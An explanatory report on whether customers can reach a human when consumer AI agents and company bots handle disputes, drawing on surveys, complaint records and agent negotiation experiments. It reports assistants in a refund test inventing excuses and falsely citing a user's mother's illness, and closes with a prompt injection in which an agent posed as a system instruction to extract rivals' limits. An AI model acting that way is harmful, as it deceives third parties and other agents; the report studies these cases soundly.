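# Guaranteed access to a human decision maker when both sides deploy AI agents

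## How consumer agents and company bots meet, and what access to a human can mean

Access to a human decision maker is a customer's ability to have a person, rather than software, settle a dispute with a company. It has become more pressing now that both sides use AI. Companies use *company bots*, such as chatbots and automated phone lines, to answer customers' questions and sometimes to decide their requests. Customers have recently begun to use *consumer agents*, AI systems that act for them, for example by claiming a refund or contesting a charge. When a consumer agent deals with a company bot, a dispute over money can start, run for days and end without any person reading any of it.

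Companies adopted bots first, largely to save money. Wilson (2026), in *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*, writes that businesses wanted bots to shorten waits, handle routine requests, and increase efficiency without a matching rise in staff. Many companies count it as a success when a request ends without a person handling it, an outcome known as *deflection*. Consumer agents are much newer. In June 2026, the lawyers Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, still treated "custobots" standing between customers and merchants as a possibility for the near future, and Meta released one that September.

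### Ana's 400 euros

Ana, an invented customer, lives in the EU. She paid 400 euros for a room on a hotel site and later cancelled. The booking page advertised free cancellation, but the site's record lists her rate as non-refundable. The sum is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, so she tells her consumer agent to get the money back and goes to work.

The agent first makes the claim. It searches her inbox for the booking number, dates and confirmation, finds where the site accepts refund requests, and sends one. Many people would gladly hand over this dull work. *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Consider How Agentic AI Could Service Consumers*, written for Consumer Reports, the American non-profit that tests products, draws on interviews about customer service. One woman complained that her ticket, confirmation, reservation and flight numbers were all in different places. A man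 in his twenties wanted "a little Karen" to do the confronting for him.

The hotel site's bot then matches the booking number to a record, reads the rate type and applies the refund rule for that type. A bot that runs on a language model can take in everything the agent writes about the booking page, but it can pay out only what the company has authorised, which for this rate is nothing. So the bot refuses the claim, and no employee of the site has looked at it.

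The agent responds by quoting the free-cancellation wording. The bot checks the record again, finds the same rate type and refuses in slightly different words. The agent tries consumer law, then the site's help pages, then the booking page again. Two people would have stopped by now, if only out of boredom. Neither system has malfunctioned, but the exchange continues because the agent's arguments can't change the database field behind the refusal, and the refusal doesn't satisfy Ana's instruction.

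That leaves *escalation*, which means moving a dispute from an automated system to a person, or from one person to a higher body. Ana's agent can ask the site for a *human representative*, a person who serves customers for the business. It can also bypass the site and take the dispute to an ombudsman, or ask Ana's bank for a chargeback, in which the bank reverses a card payment.

An agent can be as persistent as a person, though some of the people the Carnegie Mellon students interviewed doubted it. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants pursued a £350 refund for a cancelled train from London to Glasgow. The user had missed the 28-day claim window by a week, told her agent to try everything, and then became unavailable. The assistants could read the live web, but the testers intercepted every outgoing message,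 and a single language model replied as the train company, the bank, the ombudsman and everyone else. Grok 4.7, from xAI, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of the local member of parliament. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve simulated weeks. Three of the six assistants explicitly threatened court proceedings, and all six asked the bank for a chargeback.

The user's instruction more or less ordered this behaviour, and no real company answered, so the message counts are a poor guide to ordinary use. The correspondence with the bank is more informative. The bank received 152 messages across the six runs and opened no dispute. Much of the correspondence concerned identity checks that the agents could not complete without the user. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash invented a new excuse for each new check, saying first that the user was abroad and then that she was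 somewhere remote with no phone signal. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 found an email about the illness of the user's mother and falsely told five organisations that the illness explained the late claim. A person who eventually reviews such a file cannot assume that the customer has seen what her agent wrote or would stand by it.

### Dots and Muse

Two consumer agents from very large companies were on the market by late 2026, and Ana could use either. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, which are agents in its ChatGPT app. Until 2 December, they came only with a $100-a-month plan. According to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they now also come with the $20 plan, and OpenAI has opened them to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects.

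In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ana's dispute begins the same way, but OpenAI's example stops before the point where a company bot might refuse. Dots can also sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026), so a claim can come from inside the customer's own account. This may remove some of the trouble that the Vals AI assistants had in proving whom they spoke for. Payment has tighter limits. The user must approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint, though OpenAI aims to give agents more control over time (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

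Meta's agent, Muse, is geared more towards disputes. Meta launched it on 8 September for adults in the United States only, advertising that it could open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, as Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It can call customer service. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) lists product returns and getting through automated phone menus among the things Muse had helped with, and cites one user's post about a lower internet bill that Muse had negotiated. Social media posts show that such things happen, but not how often the agent tries and fails. Since November, paying users can also have Muse phone businesses and wait on hold, according to Bell's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026).

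According to internal posts described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), contractors quietly placed some of the early calls that users made through Muse. A hotel clerk who answered one of those calls would have spoken with a person acting for the customer.

Counts of users are rough. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, about six weeks after launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Not everyone with an account uses Muse regularly. Meta has since opened the service in Europe, which it announced on 7 December (*Meet Muse*, 2026). For Dots, the nearest available number is the total of paying ChatGPT subscribers, which OpenAI put at more than 100 million in early December. That total includes both consumer and business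 subscriptions, and OpenAI has not published the split (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). It is a rough measure of how many people could turn on a Dot. Neither company's figure shows how many people have used either agent in a dispute.

Some businesses refuse to deal with these agents. ABC News reported that Amazon denied Muse access to its website and showed users a notice that "unauthorized AI" broke its conditions of use. Steele mentions bans by other retailers and service providers. If the hotel site did the same, Ana's agent couldn't submit her claim, and she would have to make it herself.

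### Ordinary channels and channels built for agents

Dots and Muse mostly reach companies as a person would, through the website, email or phone. Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* calls this kind of interaction *one-sided*, meaning that a consumer's agent works through a company's existing email, chat or phone service, whether or not the company has prepared for it. An interaction is *two-sided* when the company sets up a channel for agents and the two systems exchange messages in a format both can process.

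Consumer Reports sketched what such a format might contain. An agent could send a request labelled REFUND with an order number, and the company's system could return ACCEPT or DENY. EXPLAIN would request more information about a decision, and COMPLAIN would file a complaint. ASK PERMISSION would have the agent check with its own user before using her personal information or settling anything on her behalf. The Vals AI user had made herself unavailable for this step. Free text could accompany each signal. In the simplest case, a transaction, a traveller requests a refund for airport WiFi that didn't work, and the provider pays or declines. In a negotiation, the provider might instead offer a generous coupon, and the traveller might take it.

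None of the six signals is a request for a human. Consumer Reports calls the list a strawman and expects many revisions, so the omission is hardly a considered position. But it matters because a phone line built for people usually has some way to reach staff, however well hidden, and an agent on a one-sided channel can look for it as a person would. A two-sided channel has no such route unless someone writes it into the format. Companies have good reasons to want two-sided channels, and customers might well get faster answers from them, but a designer who forgets the request for a human, or chooses to omit it, removes a route to staff that older channels had by default.

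Consumer Reports has also built a working two-sided prototype with Genesys, a company whose software runs customer service operations. Consumer Reports' *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents* describes a customer who says, "Tell AcmeShop their packaging was hard to recycle." The agent converts the sentence into the fields the support system expects, asks the customer for any missing details, and sends the result directly to the company's system. Because Genesys processes requests on its own schedule, the agent has to acknowledge the request, wait, and resume when a reply arrives. The prototype handles only feedback and does not link the message to the customer's account. Consumer Reports chose feedback because it is relatively simple, but that limits what we can learn from the prototype about disputes. A company has no reason to refuse a comment about packaging, so the difficult part of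 Ana's case never comes up.

Consumer Reports also points out that customers sometimes deal with the company themselves, and an agent that hasn't been told will carry on as if nothing had happened. Suppose an employee of the hotel site calls Ana and they agree on half the money. Unless one of them informs the agent, it may go on demanding all 400 euros from the bot.

### Contact, intervention and review

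People who say a customer should be able to "get a human" may mean quite different things, and whether Ana has any chance of being paid depends on which meaning applies.

*Human contact* is the chance to communicate with a person, who may have no power to change the outcome. California will require something like this from 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses there must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back. Suppose Ana is covered by such a rule, and a human representative calls her within ten minutes. The representative opens her booking, sees the same non-refundable rate that the bot saw, and cannot release the money, so Ana still has no refund.

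*Human review* requires much more. A person with authority to change the outcome must examine the case and decide it afresh. In Ana's case, someone opens the page where she booked, compares it with the site's record, considers which of the two should bind the company, and can pay her if she is right. The reviewer may still refuse, but Ana gets a decision from someone who could have agreed to pay.

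*Human intervention* lies between the two: a person steps into an automated process at the customer's request. How much that person must do depends on the law. An employee who confirms that the bot applied the non-refundable rule correctly has intervened in some sense, and so has one who reopens the whole case. EU data protection law uses the phrase and ties it to the *solely automated decision*, one in which no person played a real part.

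A company might offer only contact with a human because a call centre can answer the phone without any power to make exceptions. A business that automated its service to save on staff also has little reason to pay people to reopen cases the software has closed. The reverse can happen too. An employee with full authority could read Ana's file, decide it afresh and pay her without any contact between them. This may be better for a customer who has handed all the talking to an agent, since she wanted 400 euros or a good reason for a refusal, rather than a conversation.

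The right to a human decision maker is also separate from the right to a refund. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, as Malloch and Rust describe its approach, starts from the position that consumer law applies whether a human makes a decision or delegates it to a bot. On that view, the hotel site is responsible for its bot's refusal, and Ana's entitlement to a refund is the same as if a clerk had turned her down. This leaves open whether a person must decide the claim once the bot has refused it and the two systems have begun to repeat themselves. It also leaves open who may demand a human decision: Ana, who has not read the exchange, or her agent.

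## What complaints and surveys show about reaching a person

Surveys show that large majorities want to be able to reach a human when a company uses AI. It is much harder to find out how often they try and fail. There is even less evidence on whether a person would decide differently from the bot, which is what matters most for Ana.

### What people say they want

In June 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a survey of 2,122 US adults that asked where people should have a legal right to deal with a person. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), 73% wanted the right in government, 74% in education and essential services, 76% in legal proceedings and 79% in medical and mental health care. Support was also 79% for cases where an AI "decides against you", the closest to Ana's position. Daily users of AI wanted the right too. The article's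 headline mentions customer support, but ordinary retail service isn't among the settings it lists, so these figures don't measure support for a legal right to dispute a hotel booking with a person.

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies, surveyed 3,566 customers, some of them business buyers, about customer service in February and March 2026. 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier. These answers are compatible, since people may like a fast bot and still want the option of reaching a person. Among customers who were unwilling to use AI at all, the ability to switch to a person was the most common thing that might change their minds.

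Both surveys asked about access to a person, and human contact alone could satisfy most of what people said they wanted. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* addresses human review more directly. Fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as loans, hiring and parole. A loan or parole decision matters much more than a refund, though, and people might well accept an unsupervised bot for small sums.

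California lawmakers used weaker numbers when they considered a bill on human customer service. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on the bill, takes four figures from a white paper by the polling company Ipsos: 35% of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively, 77% found them frustrating, 85% said they usually need a human, and 88% preferred to talk to one. The analysis gives no sample size, country or question wording for any of these figures.

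The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) adds two surveys. In a poll by the think tank Data for Progress, 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating. In a company's own survey of 594 consumers, 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 28% of that group would wait more than five minutes. That is a fairly mild preference, and California's law gives companies 15 minutes to connect a customer to a person.

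### Trying to reach someone

Ipsos (2024) also published the full questionnaire from a May 2024 survey of 1,005 US adults. It asked what had led people to use a virtual assistant in the past six months, and they could choose several answers, including "attempting to contact a human associate." This question is more useful than the four that the Assembly analysis relied on, which aren't in the questionnaire. The last column below divides the number who chose that answer by the number who had used an assistant at all.

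| Setting | Used a virtual assistant | Did so while trying to contact a human | Share of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online retail | 61% | 33% | 55% |
| Banking and insurance | 46% | 23% | 49% |
| Telecoms and utilities | 42% | 20% | 47% |
| Travel and hospitality | 32% | 12% | 38% |

About half of the people who encountered a retailer's or a bank's virtual assistant had been looking for a member of staff at some point. Ipsos did not ask whether they found one. The sample came from online panels rather than a random sample of the population, so the percentages could easily be off by several points.

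The most quoted figure on failure comes from Qualtrics, which sells customer-survey software and AI agents for customer service. *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, conducted in the third quarter of 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. Qualtrics calls this a failure rate, but it doesn't measure whether customers could reach a person. A customer who got a useful answer from a bot and then couldn't reach anyone about a refund might not count as a failure, while one who reached a person after a pointless chat might. Half of the consumers surveyed worried that companies' use of AI would stop them from reaching a human. In the UK, 58% did, according to CXM's *Qualtrics’ UK Consumer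 Research Highlights Low Trust in AI*.

Chinese reporters tried to reach a human representative on more than ten apps, including those of the retailer JD.com and the food delivery service Ele.me, for Huanqiu's *找人工客服,咋就这么难?* (roughly, "Why is it so hard to find a human representative?"). Almost none had a one-tap route to a person, and on one platform the reporters typed the request nearly ten times without getting through. A shopper in Beijing showed them pages of circular chat with a bot, in which she reached a human only after insulting it. On a short-video platform, a team from Beijing TV needed four requests and almost six minutes to reach a person, according to Internet Info Agency's *CAA Report* (2026). These tests are small, but unlike the large surveys, they record actual attempts to reach a person.

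### Complaint records

Complaint records should be better evidence of failure than opinion polls, because a complaint usually starts from a real dispute. The most widely circulated figure is a 56.3% rise in Chinese complaints about automated customer service. Beijing Review (2025) attributed the percentage to China's State Administration for Market Regulation but gave no count. China Daily reports the regulator's count of 6,969 consumer complaints in 2024 about "intelligent customer service" in the after-sales service of online shops.

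That implies about 4,460 complaints in 2023. Cheng (2024) reported in *Regulators beef up consumer protection* that China's market regulators dealt with more than 35 million consumer complaints that year, so roughly one in 8,000 fell into this category. The 56.3% has an official source, but it describes growth from a very small base. It also doesn't isolate people who couldn't reach a human, because the category covers any complaint about these systems, including wrong answers.

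The China Consumers Association, a separate body, handled 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, about 1% fewer than a year earlier, but reported a "notable increase" in those about AI customer service and other AI tools. CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026), which reprints a China Daily article, gives no figure for the increase but describes some cases. A man named Zhou wanted a refund after buying the wrong regional version of a game pack. The company's AI kept directing him to other parts of its service, and he never reached anyone who could process the refund. A woman named Wang called a hotline after her smart lock failed, locking out her family, including a six-month-old baby. She could speak only to a robot, and after about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith.

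In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority and the consumer regulator ACM jointly told organisations that people should always be able to speak with an employee (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP and ACM*, 2025). The ACM saw a "rapid increase" in complaints about chatbots, and the data protection authority found that bots often passed dissatisfied customers to another bot, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Dutch authorites warn firms over ‘annoying’ chatbots*. Without a count, it's hard to judge how rapid the increase was. DutchNews.nl reported that the ACM's research also put the lack of human contact among consumers' biggest frustrations. Difficulty reaching online platforms was among the most frequent complaints from users the ACM interviewed in a separate exploratory study, but the regulator cautions against generalising from them.

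Britain and the United States seem to have no official count of failed handoffs from bots to people.

Even a careful count of complaints would miss most people who gave up. In the Qualtrics survey, only 29% of consumers told the company directly after a bad experience, down 7.5 points since 2021, and 30% told no one. Writing to a regulator takes even more effort. Complaint totals can also rise while service stays the same, because complaining has become easier. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre (2026) received 50.7% more submissions in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and its director pointed to simpler electronic filing and consumers' growing use of AI.

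### Half a million chats at a shoe retailer

Company records include customers who never complain. *Insights from Customers’ Chats with Bots and Human Agents* (Astvansh, 2025) analysed 478,781 chats from a US footwear chain with nearly 400 stores, covering September 2020 to August 2021 and excluding empty and test records. In December 2020, the retailer added a basic question-and-answer bot from Salesforce, which customers could ask to transfer them to a person. Human representatives handled 40,069 of the chats from the start. The bot opened the other 438,712 and passed 96,833 of those (22%) to a representative.

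The remaining 78% ended with the bot. A company that measures deflection would count them all as successes, whether the customer found their order status and left happy or closed the window in disgust. Some of these customers had probably asked for a person and not got one. Transfers to staff were one of the five main topics in the bot's messages, and the typical words for that topic included "fail", "business", "hours" and "sorry". Astvansh didn't count the failed transfers, though the transcripts could probably have shown how many there were.

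Astvansh compared how closely bots and human representatives kept to what the customer was talking about. The main topic of the customer's messages matched the human representative's in 57.8% of chats and the bot's in 42.9%. Human representatives also used wording closer to the customer's on all three measures. Shipping and payment were topics in the human representatives' messages but not in the bot's. Astvansh concludes from this that customers prefer a person for detailed or sensitive matters. Another explanation is that a basic bot had little to say about payments, so customers with payment problems had to go elsewhere.

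Astvansh then tested whether a shared topic made customers more engaged, measuring engagement by the average number of seconds a customer took between messages. Adding the topic match to a statistical model cut its prediction error from 12.86 to 12.76, and a finer measure of the match cut it to 12.71, an improvement of about 1%. More importantly, reply speed doesn't show whether anyone got a refund. A customer may type quickly because the chat is going well or because she is furious. The bot was also much more primitive than the language models companies use now, which would probably keep to the topic far better.

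### Deflection and the companies' case

Deflection is a poor measure because a customer who gives up improves the score. Entrepreneur blames it for the loops that people complain about, since it rewards bots for ending requests. Li Ya, a lawyer whom China Daily interviewed about the Chinese complaints, proposed measuring how many problems companies solve and how smoothly they transfer calls to people. Gartner warns its business clients against "containment traps" and recommends that bots offer a visible route to a person whenever their confidence is low. Its reason is commercial, since only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

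The companies' evidence for automation is strongest on speed. Even the Assembly analysis, which favours a right to human service, accepts that bots answer large volumes of routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, which shortens average response times. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went much further in July 2025, in remarks quoted in the Senate analysis. He said that AI could already do everything a company's support staff could do, without mistakes or transfers. The complaints above suggest that customers in 2025 and 2026 did not get that kind of service, even if the best models could have provided it.

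There is better evidence that newer bots resolve more requests than older ones. Gartner's *案例研究:GenAI聊天机器人解决75%客户问题* (2024), a case study in Chinese, describes how the retailer Solo Brands switched from a bot that sorted messages into fixed categories to one that used generative AI. The share of customer problems resolved by the bot rose from 40% to 75%, and fewer went to staff. The research firm Metrigy found that 64.2% of consumers rated the service they received as good or excellent in 2025, up from 55.3% a year earlier, although many things besides AI could explain the change.

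A quarter of Solo Brands' customer problems still needed more than the bot, and how well the bot handled the rest depends on what counts as "resolved". Some companies would count Ana's case as resolved because the hotel site's bot gave her a quick, final answer that matched the site's own record.

The savings are also less certain than companies hoped. Gartner ran a separate survey of 1,303 senior leaders across industries in early 2026, and only 24% of those in charge of customer service could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. Companies can gain speed without removing people. In a study described by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, human representatives who received AI-written suggestions replied 22% faster, and their messages scored higher on empathy, information and solutions.

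### Whether a person would do better

In a survey reported in ITPro's *Your customers aren’t keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced*, 80% of customers said they always or often got better outcomes when they dealt only with a human. They may be right, but the survey relied on their memories of their own cases, and nobody compared how a bot and a person handled the same case. Any advantage may also come from human representatives having more authority than the bots, in which case a bot with the same power to pay refunds might serve customers equally well.

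People can want a human involved even when they don't expect a better result. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had been proven more accurate than humans. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, 81% wanted both, and 14% still wanted a human alone. Wanting both can be reasonable, since a second reader may catch errors the first misses. But the poll shows that a large majority for human involvement, such as Gartner's 87%, is weak evidence that humans decide better.

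Part of the preference may come from suspicion of companies' motives. In the survey of 594 consumers that California's senators read, 57% thought the main reason for AI assistants was to save money or eliminate jobs. Astvansh cites 2023 experiments by Castelo and colleagues in which customers rated service from bots lower because they believed the company was cutting costs at their expense. The difference disappeared when the company shared the savings through a lower price, and customers rated the bot higher when it gave better service than a person. If customers object mainly to worse service for the same money, better bots would satisfy many of them, but would do little for a customer whose claim the bot has no authority to grant.

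None of the surveys or complaint records comes close to a convincing test. Such a test would randomly assign similar disputes to bots or to people with the same authority, then compare how many customers in each group got what they were owed.

### Disputes brought by consumer agents

All these figures describe people who dealt with companies themselves, or at least don't separate out those who sent an AI. Gartner's survey comes closest to doing so. In their most recent service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as the company's own chatbot, and use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. Of those who used generative AI, 58% had at some point used it to complete a task for them. But asking ChatGPT how to word an email is very different from sending an agent to dispute a refund, and Gartner finished its survey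 about six months before Meta released Muse. No complaint series yet seems to count disputes brought by consumer agents separately.

Once disputes handled by AI agents on both sides are common, complaint counts and surveys will become harder to interpret. The 30% of consumers who now say nothing might start to complain, since an agent can do the work for them. A company that logs requests for a human will need to know whether the customer wanted one or her agent asked routinely. A pollster who asks a customer whether she managed to reach a person may get no useful answer, because her agent made the request.

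## Experiments in which AI agents bargain and dispute with each other

Little public data exists on real disputes between consumer agents and company bots, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Researchers give one AI system a buyer's instructions and another a seller's, let them exchange messages, and check what each side ends up with. The largest of these experiments are about purchases, where a buyer who walks away from a bad offer still has her money, unlike in a dispute such as Ana's, where the hotel site keeps her 400 euros if she walks away.

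Purchase experiments show a good deal about whether agents follow their users' instructions and what happens when one side has the better model. Fewer studies cover complaints and refunds, including how well bots identify when to hand a customer to a person.

### Two agents haggle over a Toyota

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, selected 100 real products (motor vehicles, electronics and real estate). They looked up the retail prices and had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate each product's cost to the seller. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family then each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each pairing bargained over 50 of the products at five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

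The researchers gave the buyer agent the retail price and its user's budget, and instructed it to get the lowest possible price, reject anything over budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller agent also had the wholesale cost and was instructed to get the highest price it could without going below that cost. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the current offer and classified the buyer's response as acceptance, rejection or continued negotiation. The researchers counted any negotiation still going after 30 rounds as a rejection.

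One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. The five budgets for it work out as follows:

- 120% of retail: $32,394
- retail: $26,995
- halfway between retail and wholesale: $24,295.50
- wholesale: $21,596
- 80% of wholesale: $17,277

With the lowest budget, no price can satisfy both sides' instructions, so a good buyer agent should give up.

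The main measure is the *price reduction rate*, the discount as a share of the retail price. If the Camry sells for $25,346, the buyer saves $1,649, or 6.1%, and the seller makes $3,750. The discount averaged 6.1% when DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers in the study, played both sides. To measure the effect of unequal models, Zhu and colleagues replaced R1 on one side with a weaker model and compared the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The last two columns below apply the average discount from each pairing to the Camry.

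| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Camry price | Seller's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $26,188 | $4,592 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $26,147 | $4,551 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $25,624 | $4,028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $23,461 | $1,865 |
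| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $23,953 | $2,357 |

A Camry buyer who relied on GPT-3.5 would pay $842 more than one who used R1. A seller using GPT-3.5 could lose far more. Zhu and colleagues report that such a seller "earns 14.13% less", but that figure compares payments before the seller's costs are subtracted. On the Camry, the seller would lose about four-fifths of its profit.

The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's across the study. Switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 seller, while switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points for a GPT-3.5 buyer. If this carries over to disputes, a customer who pays for a better agent gains less than she might hope, because the result depends more on the company's agent than on hers.

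### Broken budgets and pointless haggling

Some buyer agents agreed to prices their users couldn't afford. GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.36% of negotiations, GPT-3.5 in 6.25% and Qwen2.5-7B in 11.76%. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were strong bargainers but still overspent in almost 3%. All the overspending occurred at the three budgets below the retail price, which implies that Qwen2.5-7B overspent in roughly one in five negotiations at those budgets. Seller agents sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of negotiations.

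Several weaker models paid more than the retail price when they had a generous budget. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, this often began when the seller asked how much the buyer could spend. With the Camry, a buyer agent might answer "$32,394" and then accept a price of $30,000, although the car was listed at $26,995. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini didn't overpay in this way. But buyers in general bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount fell by nearly nine percentage points between the tightest and the loosest budgets. A user who gives her agent access to her full bank balance may therefore pay more without ever seeing a mistake.

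Other negotiations ran to the 30-round limit, typically because the seller had stated its lowest price and the buyer kept asking for less. This happened most with weak buyer models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Some models keep negotiating when they have nothing to gain from another message. The buyer with $17,277 for a Camry is in that position, and so is Ana's agent, which keeps arguing with a bot that has no authority to pay.

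In *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Smith reports that Jiaxin Pei, one of the study's authors, concluded that people aren't ready to hand their decisions to shopping agents and might use the agents to search for information instead.

### Which failures newer models still have

GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models were already old in 2025, and nobody seems to have rerun the same experiment with current models. In the closest study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 business purchasing negotiations with nine models, the best of which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

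In the experiment, AI agents for a shop and a supplier negotiate how many units the shop will order and how much it will pay in total. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. Only the shop knows whether it expects to sell about 80 units or about 40, and the supplier considers both equally likely. The agents have up to ten rounds, know the profit formulas, and have instructions to refuse any deal that would lose money. A shop that expects to sell 40 units can expect at most $2,400 in revenue, so it should never agree to pay $2,500, however many units it gets.

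The weakest group of models accepted loss-making deals in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best group. Nearly all of these deals came from GPT-4o-mini, which accepted them in 36.2% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 20.0%. They were the only two models in the study that don't work through a problem before answering. When the best models from different companies faced each other, three of 1,440 deals lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

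GPT-4o-mini had the best record of staying within budget in the Camry study but the worst record of avoiding losses in this one. Comparing a price with a fixed budget is easy, whereas estimating profit under uncertain demand takes several steps. A model that rarely errs on simple purchases may therefore still err often on complicated ones, though the best models of late 2025 had largely stopped making either kind of mistake.

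It's less clear that agents have stopped haggling when no deal can benefit both sides. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, in about three rounds on average, but they always had a mutually beneficial deal available. The Camry buyer's lowest budget left no such deal. The Vals AI test is closer to the Camry case, since its assistants kept pursuing a refund whose deadline had passed.

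Differences in model strength still affect how the profit is split. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the joint profit. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer. The pattern is less consistent between models from different companies. Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to its American rivals.

How the agents divided the profit depended most on how patient they were told to be. The prompts set how much each side lost by waiting another round, and this setting accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain. A company can tell its bot to be patient without spending anything. In a refund dispute, the company can also actually wait, because it holds the money while the dispute continues.

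### Real people and a broken bicycle

The best evidence on whether people notice that their agent did badly comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which used 69 of the company's own employees rather than simulated buyers. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the items on Slack for a week with a budget of $100 per person, and the employees could not intervene. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people later brought in the goods.

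Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its best. Participants didn't know this. Those with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A folding bike in need of repair sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

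Participants rated the fairness of the deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. That is too few people to rule out a real preference for Opus. Anthropic also charges more for its larger models, so it has some interest in showing that they get better deals. Still, the price differences were large for such cheap goods, and the ratings of individual deals show no sign that people noticed them.

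An owner could hardly have seen the problem from her own deal, because someone who receives $38 for a broken bike doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. One participant did notice a different kind of mistake: his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### What agents reveal and what they accept

The effect of instructions is easier to isolate when every agent runs on the same model. In a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

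Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals, but when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents got less than dominant ones. Warmth helped mostly by keeping negotiations from ending without a deal. An agent named "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions demanded ruthless tactics, often got nothing because the other agents walked away.

This may not carry over to refunds, where a company that breaks off talks has no sale to lose.

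The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss then used their limits to bargain. Such a message is a *prompt injection*, text that gets an AI system to follow commands from someone other than its user. A user who saw only the final price would have no reason to suspect the injection.

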